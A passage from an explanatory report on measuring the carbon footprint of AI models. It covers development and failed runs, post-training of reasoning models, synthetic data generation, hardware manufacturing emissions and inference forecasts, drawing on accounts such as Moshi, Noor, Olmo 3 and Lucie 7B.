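Some of the disclosed values are plainly wrong. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a stated footprint of 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times GPT-3's, although its training took about a hundredth as many operations. The figure no longer appears on the model's page. At the other extreme, a text-moderation model had a stated footprint of 0.04 grams, which is what running one GPU for about a second emits. *Hugging Carbon* excluded 46 models because of errors like these.

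### An estimate for thousands of open models

*Hugging Carbon* fills the gaps with estimates. It puts the training emissions of the 5,227 popular models at 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, give or take 24,000, as of August 2025. Language models account for about 36,000 tonnes of that total, which also includes image and video models. The total excludes closed models, so it is a lower bound for the industry.

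A few very large runs dominate the total. Llama 3.1 405B accounts for an estimated 8,176 tonnes, or about 14%, while all the fine-tuned models together account for about 4,000 tonnes.

The method depends on what each developer disclosed:

| Information available | Method | Share of emissions | Assumed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and running time, or equivalent | Direct calculation | 33% | 10% |
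| Number of operations only | Regression on operations, grid and GPU type | 60% | 55% |
| Number of parameters, or nothing | Regression on parameters, or the average for similar models | 7% | 120% |

The regressions are statistical formulas fitted to models with better data. In the regression based on operations, ten times as many means nearly seven times the emissions, and H100-type chips emit 56% less than A100-type chips for the same work on the same grid. In the regression based on parameters, ten times as many means 28 times the emissions, which makes sense because developers usually train larger models on more text.

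Weighting the three uncertainties by their share of emissions and adding them gives about 45%, which the paper reports as roughly 40%. This method assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. It would overstate the total uncertainty if the errors were independent, but the estimates share assumptions about chip speed and server power, so a mistake in either would affect thousands of models at once.

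To test the regressions, the researchers took models with good data, hid part of it and estimated the emissions again. When they used only the number of operations, half of the estimates were within 57% of the original value and 90% were within 120%. When they used only the number of parameters, those ranges widened to 99% and 192%. The estimates are accurate enough for a total across thousands of models, but not for ranking two of them.

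The researchers also compared their estimates with the 292 disclosed figures. After they removed the most extreme cases, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two. This is weaker support than it seems, because many of the disclosed figures were calculated in much the same way as the estimates. The estimate for BLOOM, 25 tonnes, is close to the 24.7 tonnes for its GPUs alone but half of the full 50.5. For OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in the 2025 OLMo account, the estimate is 30 tonnes and the disclosed figure is 18. The disclosed figure counts only GPU power and PUE, and applying Olmo 3's multiplier of 1.74 would raise it to 31.

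## Development compute: experiments, failed runs and post-training

Development compute includes experiments, failed runs and models that the team finished but never released. The basic equation applies to these runs as well as the final one. Keeping records is harder than applying the equation, because a team has few reasons to document the hundreds of runs before the one it will publish.

### Keeping a log

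Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters, has unusually complete records. The French laboratory Kyutai built it over nine months and shared its logs of 3,534 training runs, along with totals for the text model underneath. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, divided the computing time by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of computing time |
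|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety tests | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final training | under 4% |

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part matters. Kyutai ran most of its ablations after the final model was ready, largely for the research paper. The ablations used nearly three times as much compute as the final training run.

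The number of runs is a poor guide to their emissions. Kyutai's 80 ablation and safety runs used about as much computing as its 1,472 failed runs, because the team cancelled most of the failures quickly. Across the project, 13% of the runs used 89% of the computing time. A log can therefore omit a few hundred short debugging jobs and still be useful, as long as it includes the long runs.

The simplest way to get such a log is to tag every job at launch with its project, model, stage, purpose, site, and GPU type and count. The system should record the start and end times however the job ends, and someone can add the outcome later. Teams also need a rule for what counts as a failure. López-Rauhut and colleagues count a run as failed only if its results were too poor to help in choosing settings, so a disappointing run that ruled out a setting counts as tuning.

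Some systems keep no record of failed runs. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a small project that built an intelligence test for AI on rented notebook services, where each notebook's log recorded a run only if it ended normally. The project therefore estimated its GPU time from the services' weekly quotas, at between 385 and 422 hours. Judging by the runs that finished, producing the results once would take about 130 hours. Development, failures and restarts accounted for the other two thirds of the total.

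An accountant also has to decide where shared experiments belong. In scaling-law experiments, a team trains a series of small models and extrapolates the results to a larger one, and the findings may guide every model in a family. Reporting the experiments' emissions for the whole family, as Morrison and colleagues do for Olmo 3, avoids an arbitrary split. Experiments from earlier projects are harder to assign. Kyutai was a new laboratory and built Moshi from scratch, so the logs include exploratory work that an established laboratory might have done years before under another project's name. Lakim and colleagues suggest that later projects could share the emissions from Noor's experiments. As with filtered text, it is safer to leave the emissions with the project that ran the experiments and tell later users where they are counted.

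### Noor's experiments

Noor's team trained small models to test ways of splitting Arabic into tokens, check the dataset and model design, and establish scaling laws. The models had between 100 million and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 to 30 billion tokens. These experiments took 16,800 A100-hours on MeluXina in Luxembourg. Judging by the number of operations required, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens would take about 750 A100-hours at the speed of Noor's main training, so the total is enough for roughly 22 runs of that size or several hundred small ones.

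Lakim and colleagues put the electricity at 10.7 MWh and the emissions at 0.65 tonnes. Their description of the servers gives a slightly higher result. Each server has four GPUs of 400 watts and two processors of 280 watts:

(4 × 400 W + 2 × 280 W) / 4 = 540 W per GPU

16,800 hours × 0.54 kW × 1.35 = 12.2 MWh

The published 10.7 MWh matches 470 watts per GPU, the value for the eight-GPU servers in the Emirates. Using the correct value for the servers in Luxembourg adds 1.6 MWh but less than 0.1 tonnes of emissions, because the electricity there has a low carbon intensity. The estimate for Noor's smallest model contains the same mistake.

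Research and development, including text filtering, used 13.1 MWh, or 22% of Noor's electricity, but emitted 1.6 tonnes, or 4% of its carbon. At the Emirates' 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, the GPU experiments alone would have emitted 6.4 tonnes, as much as all the flights. The small carbon share therefore reflects where the team ran its experiments more than how many it ran.

Development compute has grown much faster than model size, at least in the Olmo accounts. Olmo 3's largest model is two and a half times the size of Noor's, but its development took about 400 times as many GPU-hours, on faster chips. Lakim and colleagues had expected development compute to grow roughly in proportion to model size, partly because bugs in large models take more compute to find.

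### OLMo in 2025

The 2025 OLMo account covers models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. Morrison and colleagues recorded 813 development runs, which used 680,000 GPU-hours to test starting values for the parameters, mixtures of training text and other settings. The 7-billion-parameter group accounted for 65 tonnes of emissions and the 13-billion-parameter group for 46, together about 70% of the development total.

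| Source | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Development | 159 t |
| Final training runs | 312 t |
| Hardware manufacturing | 22 t |
| Total | 493 t |

Development emissions were 51% of those from final training, or 34% of the two combined. The Olmo 3 paper confuses these two percentages when it says that development made up about half of total compute in the earlier result. In GPU-hours, development was 41% of the total. López-Rauhut and colleagues correctly attribute two thirds of the emissions in the 2025 account to final runs.

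Even the 34% depends on what counts as development. The 312 tonnes for final runs include about 29 tonnes for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting these models as development gives 188 tonnes for development and 283 for final runs, which raises development's share of the combined total to 40%.

### Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 account is much larger, and development dominates it:

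| Source | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 2,757 t | 65% |
| Synthetic data generation | 675 t | 16% |
| Final training runs | 647 t | 15% |
| Hardware manufacturing | 172 t | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 t | 100% |

Morrison and colleagues call this total roughly eight times larger than the 493 tonnes in the 2025 account, but only the new account applies the 1.74 multiplier for other computing equipment. Applying it to the old account as well gives about 842 tonnes, which makes the growth about fivefold. The old account also has no line for synthetic data. Excluding synthetic data and its share of the hardware from the new account reduces the growth to about 4.2-fold.

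Leaving out data generation, development makes up 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, twice the 41% in the earlier account. Morrison and colleagues break the hours down by stage. Mid-training follows pretraining and is a shorter phase on carefully chosen text. The table combines it with data-mixing experiments and long-document training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives a reward when a program verifies its answer.

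| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development's share of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

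Morrison and colleagues explain the rise by the growing number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their figures only partly support this. Without the three post-training stages, development's share would still be 79%, and the team had already experimented with both pretraining and mid-training for the 2025 account. So most of the rise comes from far more experimentation in those two stages. Mid-training stands out, with 39 hours of experiments for every hour of final runs. Better record-keeping may also explain some of the rise, but neither account provides a way to check.

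The high percentages for post-training are also easy to misread. Preference optimisation has one of the highest development shares, but its experiments make up only 1% of all development hours. Pretraining has the most development hours but the lowest share, because its final runs are so long.

### Why reasoning models take more post-training

The 32-billion-parameter Think model used 17 times as much electricity in its own post-training as the Instruct model of the same size. The table shows electricity use for the final runs in kilowatt-hours, including data-centre overhead.

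| Stage | 7B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Instruct | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 196 | – | 875 | – |
| Preference optimisation | 152 | 190 | 441 | 499 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 157 | 2,220 | 768 | 12,148 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 4,141 | 6,114 | 3,575 | 85,817 |
| Total | 4,646 | 8,524 | 5,659 | 98,464 |

Generating answers accounts for 87% of the total for the larger Think model. Reinforcement learning needs fresh attempts from the model, called rollouts. One group of GPUs generates the rollouts and another uses them to update the model. Generation is slower because the model must produce each rollout one token at a time, but can process a finished rollout many tokens at a time. Generation took about eight times as long as the corresponding update, so the GPUs that update the model were idle about 75% of the time.

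The idle GPUs still drew 130 to 220 watts each, while those generating rollouts drew about 600. Adding more GPUs for generation helps only up to a point, because the rest have to wait for the slowest rollouts. The team had already put considerable work into efficiency, including by filling the gaps that short answers leave in a batch, which by its own estimate avoided wasting 54% of the computing.

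Most of the difference between Think and Instruct comes from the length of their answers. Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and its training also ran for more steps. The larger Think model learned from about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, about 33 times as many as Instruct's 564 million. Morrison and colleagues argue that the results justify the compute. Compared with preference optimisation alone, reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 or 6 points on complex reasoning.

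The 17-fold gap is specific to this pair of models. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Think used only 1.8 times as much electricity as Instruct, partly because the smaller Instruct model used more electricity on rollouts than the larger one. The 17-fold figure also excludes a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both variants share, which took 24,864 kWh for the larger size. Counting it in full for each variant reduces the gap to fourfold. With the base model included as well, Think used only 6% more electricity than Instruct.

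These are all final runs, and the experiments behind them were much larger. If the GPUs drew the same power in development as in the final runs, reinforcement learning experiments emitted about 410 tonnes, compared with 38 tonnes for the final reinforcement learning of all four models. An account that covers only the final post-training runs would therefore miss most of the emissions from post-training.

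### Generating training data

Olmo 3's developers used existing models on the Frontier supercomputer to generate examples for fine-tuning and preference optimisation. They also tested problems for reinforcement learning there and discarded those the model already solved too often to learn from. According to the published figures, which rely on the Texas cluster's overhead, this work used about 2,030 MWh, slightly more than all the final training runs together.

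The number of GPU-hours depends on what counts as a GPU. Each of Frontier's AMD processors contains two chips, which Morrison and colleagues count separately, giving 4.9 million GPU-hours for data generation. Counting whole processors would halve these hours and double the power per GPU. The emissions would stay the same, but data generation's share of the project's GPU-hours would fall from 37% to 23%.

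Synthetic data doesn't fit neatly into either development or final training. The released models learned from some of it, which makes that part final training, but the team may have discarded the rest after experiments, and the Olmo 3 account does not separate the two. Development makes up 84% of the emissions from Olmo 3's electricity if all the synthetic data counts as development, and 68% if none does. Listing synthetic data on its own line, as the Olmo 3 account does, lets readers calculate both shares.

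### How novelty changes the share

Final training makes up 78% of GPU-hours in Noor's account, 59% in the 2025 OLMo account, 18% in Olmo 3's and less than 4% in Moshi's. Estimating development compute by applying the same multiplier to every model's final run would therefore give badly wrong results for many of them.

One reason for the range is that some models have fewer precedents than others, as the parts of Moshi show. The final run took 15.5% of the computing spent on its text model, which followed established methods. The share was 3.9% for the pretraining of the main speech model, which had few precedents, and 0.9% for the component that turns sound into tokens. Developers of text models can rely on published scaling laws and test ideas on small models. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full scale because speech models have no such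 body of results.

Moshi's project emitted 319 tonnes, including hardware manufacturing, so its final training accounts for at most about 13 tonnes. This estimate assumes every run drew the same power per GPU, because Kyutai had no measurements. López-Rauhut and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the electricity used by debugging and early experiments, whose code was less efficient. The total also omits extra servers that Kyutai rented for three months at an unknown location.

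Developers can also control how much computing they use to measure progress. Kyutai regularly tested its unfinished models during training, which took 10% of the computing time. Some of that testing saves electricity by revealing a bad run early, but López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest testing less often and on smaller samples. They also recommend debugging on small models and cheaper hardware, and closely watching any experiment that will take more than a GPU-month.

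### What spending shows about carbon

The largest developers publish no such logs, but some information about their spending is available. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs:

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
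|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the documents for their stock market listings in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run by dividing its number of operations by an assumed GPU speed to get GPU-hours, then multiplying these by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They allowed three months between the spending and a model's release.

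OpenAI's figures are less certain. Epoch AI, which published both analyses, took them from press reports of documents shown to investors in 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the true figure were $1 billion, final runs would account for 12% of the total instead of 9.6%. GPT-4.5 makes up roughly $390 million of the $480 million estimated for final runs. That estimate uses the middle of the ranges Epoch AI assumed for its training, which were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days.

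The other two estimates also have wide margins of error. MiniMax makes video models as well as language models, and one video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the cost of training its video models lowers MiniMax's share for final runs to about 12%, but this is too low because its total spending still includes video research. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the machines it owns, so its true share for final runs may be lower. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for how efficiently GPUs run during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive.

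Morrison and colleagues cite these results in support of their own finding that Olmo 3's final runs took 18% of GPU-hours. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as research and development, so a fairer comparison would include it for Olmo 3 too. Final runs then account for 16% of the project's electricity, still between the figures for OpenAI and MiniMax. This agreement is decent evidence that final runs usually account for a minority of the computing at laboratories developing new models. It is weaker evidence about carbon, because converting spending into emissions requires three further assumptions.

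Using spending to estimate the final run's share of compute assumes, among other things, that every GPU-hour costs the same. If a company pays less per hour for the final run's long reservation than for short experiments, the final run's share of spending will be smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

Another assumption is that GPUs draw the same power in final runs and other research. A GPU waiting for an engineer to fix a bug costs as much to rent as a busy one but uses less electricity. If final runs take 10% of the spending, and GPUs doing other research draw 70% as much power on average, final runs use 10 / (10 + 0.7 × 90), or 14%, of the electricity. The difference was small for Olmo 3, whose development took 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of GPU energy.

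Denain and Wu's point about lower utilisation implies that the gap between development and final training would be smaller if measured in operations, because GPUs that spend more time waiting perform fewer operations for the same money. Morrison and colleagues wrongly conclude that the gap would be even larger.

The remaining assumption, that all the work uses equally clean electricity, matters most. Noor's experiments took 22% of its GPU-hours, so at a single rental price they would also have taken 22% of GPU spending. But they caused less than 3% of the emissions from GPU computing, because the team ran them on cleaner electricity in Luxembourg and did most of the final training in the Emirates. The companies' financial documents don't give the location of each job, so nobody can make the same correction for OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai.

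Spending figures can still reveal growth in total computing that final training runs alone don't show. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. But its projected spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop overall than GPT-4.5.

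## Making the hardware

A GPU-hour spent on a failed experiment uses up as much of a machine's working life as an hour of final training, so it carries the same share of the emissions from making that machine. Accountants work out the share by amortisation, which spreads the manufacturing emissions over the hours the machine will work:

manufacturing share = manufacturing emissions / (lifetime in hours × utilisation) × hours used

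The manufacturing emissions assigned to each GPU-hour depend on utilisation, the fraction of its life that a GPU spends running jobs. For the 2025 OLMo models, Morrison and colleagues spread 463 kg per GPU over every hour of four years, which gives 13 grams per GPU-hour, or 22 tonnes for the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours. This assumes that the GPUs are never idle. If they ran jobs only half the time, the figures would double to 26 grams per GPU-hour and 44 tonnes for the project.

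Morrison and colleagues took the 463 kg figure from BLOOM's account, not from data for the H100s that trained the models. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues point out in *More than Carbon* (2025) that BLOOM's account relied on data for a comparable server and an estimate for the GPUs. Morrison and colleagues also counted the mining of rare earth metals, which added only 13 grams over a GPU's entire life.

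The Olmo 3 account applies the same 13 grams per GPU-hour to all 13.2 million GPU-hours, which gives 172 tonnes. About 63 tonnes of that is for the AMD processors on Frontier. Morrison and colleagues count each of these processors as two GPUs, so they assign it the manufacturing emissions of two H100s. If making a whole AMD processor emits about as much as making one H100, the AMD share should be about 32 tonnes and the hardware total about 140 tonnes.

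### The Lucie 7B assessment

Léobet and colleagues had much more detailed information about one computing centre. The H100 section of Jean Zay has 364 servers with four GPUs each. The table shows the emissions from making and running it, and the share attributed to Lucie 7B.

| Source | Manufacturing total | Assumed life | Per year | Lucie's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and GPUs | 748 t | 10 years | 74.8 t | 3.8 t |
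| Storage | 541 t | 9 years | 60.1 t | 3.0 t |
| Power supply equipment | 268 t | 25 years | 10.7 t | 0.5 t |
| Cooling equipment | 612 t | 20 years | 30.6 t | 1.5 t |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 t | 0.9 t |
| Electricity | – | – | 223.5 t | 11.3 t |
| Total | 2,169 t | | 417.5 t | 21.1 t |

Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours over about three months, roughly 5% of what the section supplies in a year. Electricity makes up 54% of total emissions, at the French carbon intensity of 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing makes up 42%, and leaks and diesel the remaining 4%. Léobet and colleagues group leaks and diesel with manufacturing, for a combined 46%, although both occur while the centre is running.

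The electricity figure comes from meter readings over the last 273 days of 2025, scaled up to a year, so it reflects the average job on the H100 section rather than Lucie's own power use. The section's servers and storage use 8,512 MWh a year, and Léobet and colleagues add 1,787 MWh for cooling and power conversion, which gives a PUE of 1.21. Their figures for the whole centre imply a PUE of 1.36. The H100 section's efficient warm-water cooling may explain the difference. But if the section took a share of the centre's overhead in proportion to its electricity use, its emissions would rise by 28 tonnes a year, and Lucie's total would be 22.5 tonnes.

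The figures for power and cooling equipment may be too high. Léobet and colleagues reused values from 2020, four years before the centre installed the H100s. If that equipment also serves the older sections, their users should account for part of its manufacturing emissions. The accounting method has an overall uncertainty of about ±20%, which would put Lucie's total between 17 and 25 tonnes, but Léobet and colleagues did not apply this uncertainty to their results.

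### How the boundary and lifetime change the result

The manufacturing footprint of an H100 depends on how much of the surrounding equipment is counted. Léobet and colleagues start with Nvidia's figure of 164 kg for the GPU alone. The rest of each server adds 1,400 kg, or 350 kg for each of its four GPUs, which brings the total to 514 kg per GPU. Adding storage, power supply and cooling equipment raises it to about 1.5 tonnes.

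The next table converts these figures into grams per GPU-hour at Jean Zay's utilisation of 89%. The lifetimes in the column headings apply to the GPUs and servers. For the other equipment, the table uses the lifetimes that Léobet and colleagues assumed.

| What the figure includes | Manufacturing per GPU | 4-year life | 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 alone | 164 kg | 5.2 g | 2.1 g |
| With its share of the server | 514 kg | 16.4 g | 6.6 g |
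| With storage, power and cooling too | 1,490 kg | 25.3 g | 15.5 g |

The largest result is twelve times the smallest, though all six are for the same GPU doing the same work. If the servers and GPUs lasted four years, Lucie's total would rise from 21.1 to 26.7 tonnes, and manufacturing and leaks would make up 58% of the new total.

Léobet and colleagues chose ten years because Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work. They assign a tenth of the manufacturing emissions to each year. Under the amortisation formula, the intensive years should get a larger share because they supply more GPU-hours. If nobody used the machines after the sixth year, Lucie's total would be 23.6 tonnes. Ten years is therefore a generous assumption, though reusing the machines does justify assigning somewhat less to the intensive years.

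Results also depend on the database. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, uses 886 kg for an H100 with an eighth of its server. That is 72% more than the 514 kg at Jean Zay, which includes a quarter of a server. *Green500* (2026) describes Kuma, a cluster of 80 H100 servers, and estimates 387 tonnes for making the servers, network, storage and spare parts, or 1.2 tonnes per GPU. Over six years of constant use, this is 23 grams per GPU-hour. The estimate leaves out the building and the cooling equipment as minor contributions, although cooling equipment makes up 28% of the manufacturing total at Jean Zay.

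### Why the grid matters so much

Electricity for Olmo 3's final training runs in Texas emitted 435 grams per GPU-hour. The 13 grams for manufacturing are 3% of that. At Jean Zay, electricity emits 19.6 grams per GPU-hour, and manufacturing and leaks add 17.

Most of this contrast comes from the carbon intensity of the grid. If the H100 section at Jean Zay ran on Texan electricity at 332 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each GPU-hour would emit 300 grams. The same 17 grams for manufacturing and leaks would then make up 5% of the total instead of 46%. The remaining gap between 300 and 435 grams comes from differences in the jobs and in the method. The Olmo 3 account estimates the power of other equipment, while Jean Zay's figure comes from meters.

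At Jean Zay, emissions from electricity and hardware manufacturing would be equal at a grid carbon intensity of about 19 grams per kilowatt-hour. France's was 19.6 grams in 2025, so electricity emissions are already only slightly higher. Léobet and colleagues conclude that further cuts at the centre will increasingly depend on longer lifetimes, reuse and cleaner GPU manufacturing. These measures make sense in France but would achieve little in Texas, where doubling the life of the GPUs would cut emissions by about 1.5%.

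*Green500* gives a similar range for Kuma, with manufacturing emissions equal to 10–60% of those from use. The upper end matches 23 grams per GPU-hour from manufacturing and 40 grams from clean electricity. The lower end should be about 5%, because the paper's high case for electricity is 500 grams per GPU-hour.

### What manufacturers and researchers have published

Nvidia published carbon footprints for two products in its 2026 financial year, according to its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*. Each covers a baseboard, the large circuit board that holds eight GPUs and the chips connecting them. The *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg for the H100 version, or 164 kg per GPU. Memory accounts for 42% of this, the GPUs and other chips for 25%, and heatsinks and other thermal parts for 18%.

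The consultancy WSP carried out the study, and a third party reviewed it. The 164 kg figure covers emissions from mining to the finished baseboard. It leaves out use and disposal, and everything a customer adds to make a working server, including the main processors, their memory and the drives. It is therefore far too low to use as each GPU's share of a complete server's footprint.

Readers also cannot check the calculation, because the summary gives only totals by type of component. Nvidia says suppliers provided data for over 92% of the product by weight, but weight is a poor guide to carbon. Memory chips weigh little, and Nvidia does not name memory among the components with supplier data, though "key ICs" (integrated circuits) may include it.

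Falk and colleagues took apart the older A100 card to collect their own data. They dissolved the packaging of some chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, then ground up other components to identify the elements in them. The GPU chip and its memory cause about 82% of the carbon emissions from making the card. The teardown data changed the carbon estimate only modestly but raised the estimate for depletion of minerals and metals by a third. Copper in the heatsink is the main contributor to that depletion and to the toxic effects of manufacturing.

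Falk and colleagues estimate that running the card for three years on French electricity causes about 87% of its lifetime emissions, which seems to conflict with the 54% at Jean Zay. The shares differ partly because Falk and colleagues count only the card, and partly because they use a different figure for emissions per kilowatt-hour. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, cite an estimate of 126 kg for making the same card. Over three years at 400 watts, the card would use 10,512 kWh, so electricity would have to emit at least 80 grams per kilowatt-hour to reach 87%. At 21.7 grams, its share would be about 64%.

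Google has published more complete data than any other manufacturer, covering the tensor processing units (TPUs) it designs for AI. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined Google's confidential manufacturing data with a model of chip production. Their figures for embodied emissions range from 386 kg for a TPU v4i to 1,101 kg for a TPU v5p. These include a share of the server and the data centre building, but not racks, network equipment or separate storage.

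Buildings account for 15 to 20% of these totals. For the TPU v5p, this is 218 kg, more than Nvidia's figure for an entire H100. Lucie's account could leave out its building because it was old, but that reason doesn't apply to a laboratory that trains in a new data centre.

Schneider and colleagues also show that hardware's share of emissions depends on how emissions from electricity are counted. Over six years, the electricity used by a TPU v5p accounts for 11.5 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 4.3 tonnes by the market-based method. Embodied emissions make up 9% of the total in the first case and 20% in the second. They would make up the whole total if Google bought enough clean power to report zero emissions from electricity.

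Noor's account leaves out hardware for lack of published data. That reason no longer holds for its GPUs, which were A100s, and Morrison and colleagues' 2026 statement that GPU manufacturers do not disclose this information is no longer accurate either. An accountant still has to use figures from other machines for the servers, network and cooling. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but leaving hardware out treats its emissions as zero, which is certainly wrong.

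### Newer machines emit more to make

Morand and colleagues estimated the manufacturing emissions of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. They rose from about 50 kg per card to about 200. The estimates come from a simple formula:

card emissions = 1.97 kg × chip area in cm² + 1.84 kg × gigabytes of memory + 33.4 kg

For the H100, the formula gives 225 kg, 37% more than Nvidia's figure. Part of the difference arises because the two figures are for different cards. The 176 kg that Morand and colleagues attribute to memory is for 96 gigabytes, but the GPUs on Nvidia's baseboard have 80. With 80 gigabytes, the formula gives 197 kg, 20% more than Nvidia's figure.

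The formula probably exaggerates the growth in memory emissions, because it assumes that a gigabyte takes up the same area of silicon on every card, although manufacturers have packed memory more densely over time. It probably understates the growth in emissions from the main chip, because it uses data from an older manufacturing process and newer ones emit more per square centimetre. The exact rate of increase is therefore uncertain, but manufacturers' own figures also show an increase. Nvidia puts emissions for the baseboard of its newer B200 GPUs at 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU, which is 73% more than for the H100.

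Nvidia nevertheless reports a 24% reduction in embodied emissions per unit of computing from the H100 board to the B200 board. The B200 has 2.25 times the rated speed of the H100, and dividing each board's footprint by its speed gives a fall of 23%. Google's Ironwood chip likewise has higher embodied emissions than the TPU v5p but lower emissions per operation, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

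Emissions per operation are the right measure for a fixed job, such as training a model of a given size, but companies keep buying more machines, so they are a poor guide to the industry's total. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000. Quarterly sales rose from about 200,000 cards in early 2022 to more than a million by the end of 2024. Greenpeace's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled* reports a renewable electricity share of only 24% among the top 20 manufacturing suppliers in East Asia, so cleaner factories could cut the emissions per card considerably.

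Short lifetimes would further increase the share for manufacturing. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede (2026) models the growth of AI data centres with manufacturing emissions per server that change over time. In the worst case, embodied emissions reach the same order of magnitude as operational ones. Vanderbauwhede assumes that servers last three years and considers this conservative because companies replace GPU servers after 1.5 to 2 years. However, a replaced server may remain in use for years. Nvidia helps customers resell older machines, and treating a server's life as over when its first owner sells it assigns too much of the manufacturing emissions to that owner.

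Whether early replacement reduces emissions depends on the grid's carbon intensity. At rated speed and power, one B200 drawing 1,000 watts does the work of 2.25 H100s, which together draw 1,575 watts. With a PUE of 1.2, the switch saves 0.69 kWh an hour. In Texas, this would offset the 284 kg of emissions from making the B200 in about 52 days of constant use, not counting emissions from making a new server to hold it. In France it would take 2.2 years, and by then, on Vanderbauwhede's figures, the company would already have replaced the B200.

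## Deployment

The emissions from building a model stop when the developer releases it, but those from inference grow for as long as people use it. An account of deployment therefore starts from a single token or query and multiplies by the amount of use:

deployment emissions = number of queries × energy per query × carbon intensity

The energy per query should cover the whole data centre, including cooling and idle machines. The total number of queries is a forecast until the model goes out of service.

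A company that runs its own closed model can measure the model's energy use and knows which grids supply it. Nobody has this information for an open model, because anyone can run it anywhere. Emissions can vary widely with location. BLOOM's developers trained it in France at 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. An 18-day test deployment then used about 4 Wh and emitted 1.5 grams per prompt, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Those two numbers imply about 375 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than six times the figure for training.

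### Noor's forecast

Lakim and colleagues based their inference forecast for Noor on their experience with another large language model service. They assumed that one A100 generates 72,000 tokens an hour, or 20 a second. The GPU draws 400 watts, its share of the server's processors draws 70, and the data centre has a PUE of 1.1:

470 W × 1 hour × 1.1 = 517 Wh

517 Wh / 72,000 tokens = 0.0072 Wh, or 26 joules, per token

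The forecast counts only generated tokens. Lakim and colleagues found that prompt length made little difference up to about 512 tokens. They also assumed a batch size of 1, meaning the GPU works on one request at a time.

Training the 13-billion-parameter model took 22.9 MWh, or 82 billion joules. At 26 joules per token, the break-even point, where inference has used as much energy as training, comes after about 3.2 billion tokens, which the paper gives as 3 billion. It would be 5.8 billion tokens for all four Noor models and 8.2 billion for all the project's electricity.

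These break-even points are for electricity, while those for carbon depend on where the model runs. Training the largest model emitted 13.7 tonnes on the Emirates' grid, which emits 600 grams per kilowatt-hour. Inference on a grid at the world average of 475 grams would match that after 4 billion tokens. In France, at 56 grams, it would take 34 billion. A cleaner grid for inference raises the break-even point even though it lowers total emissions, so a high break-even point can mean either high emissions from training or low emissions from inference.

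Lakim and colleagues showed how quickly use can add up by taking a 2021 report that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. They estimated daily emissions of 30 tonnes at the world average and 3.5 tonnes in France. But 4.5 billion tokens at 26 joules each would emit about 15 tonnes at the world average. The published figures therefore imply two tokens per word, which the paper does not state. A common rule of thumb for English is 1.3 tokens per word, which would give 20 tonnes.

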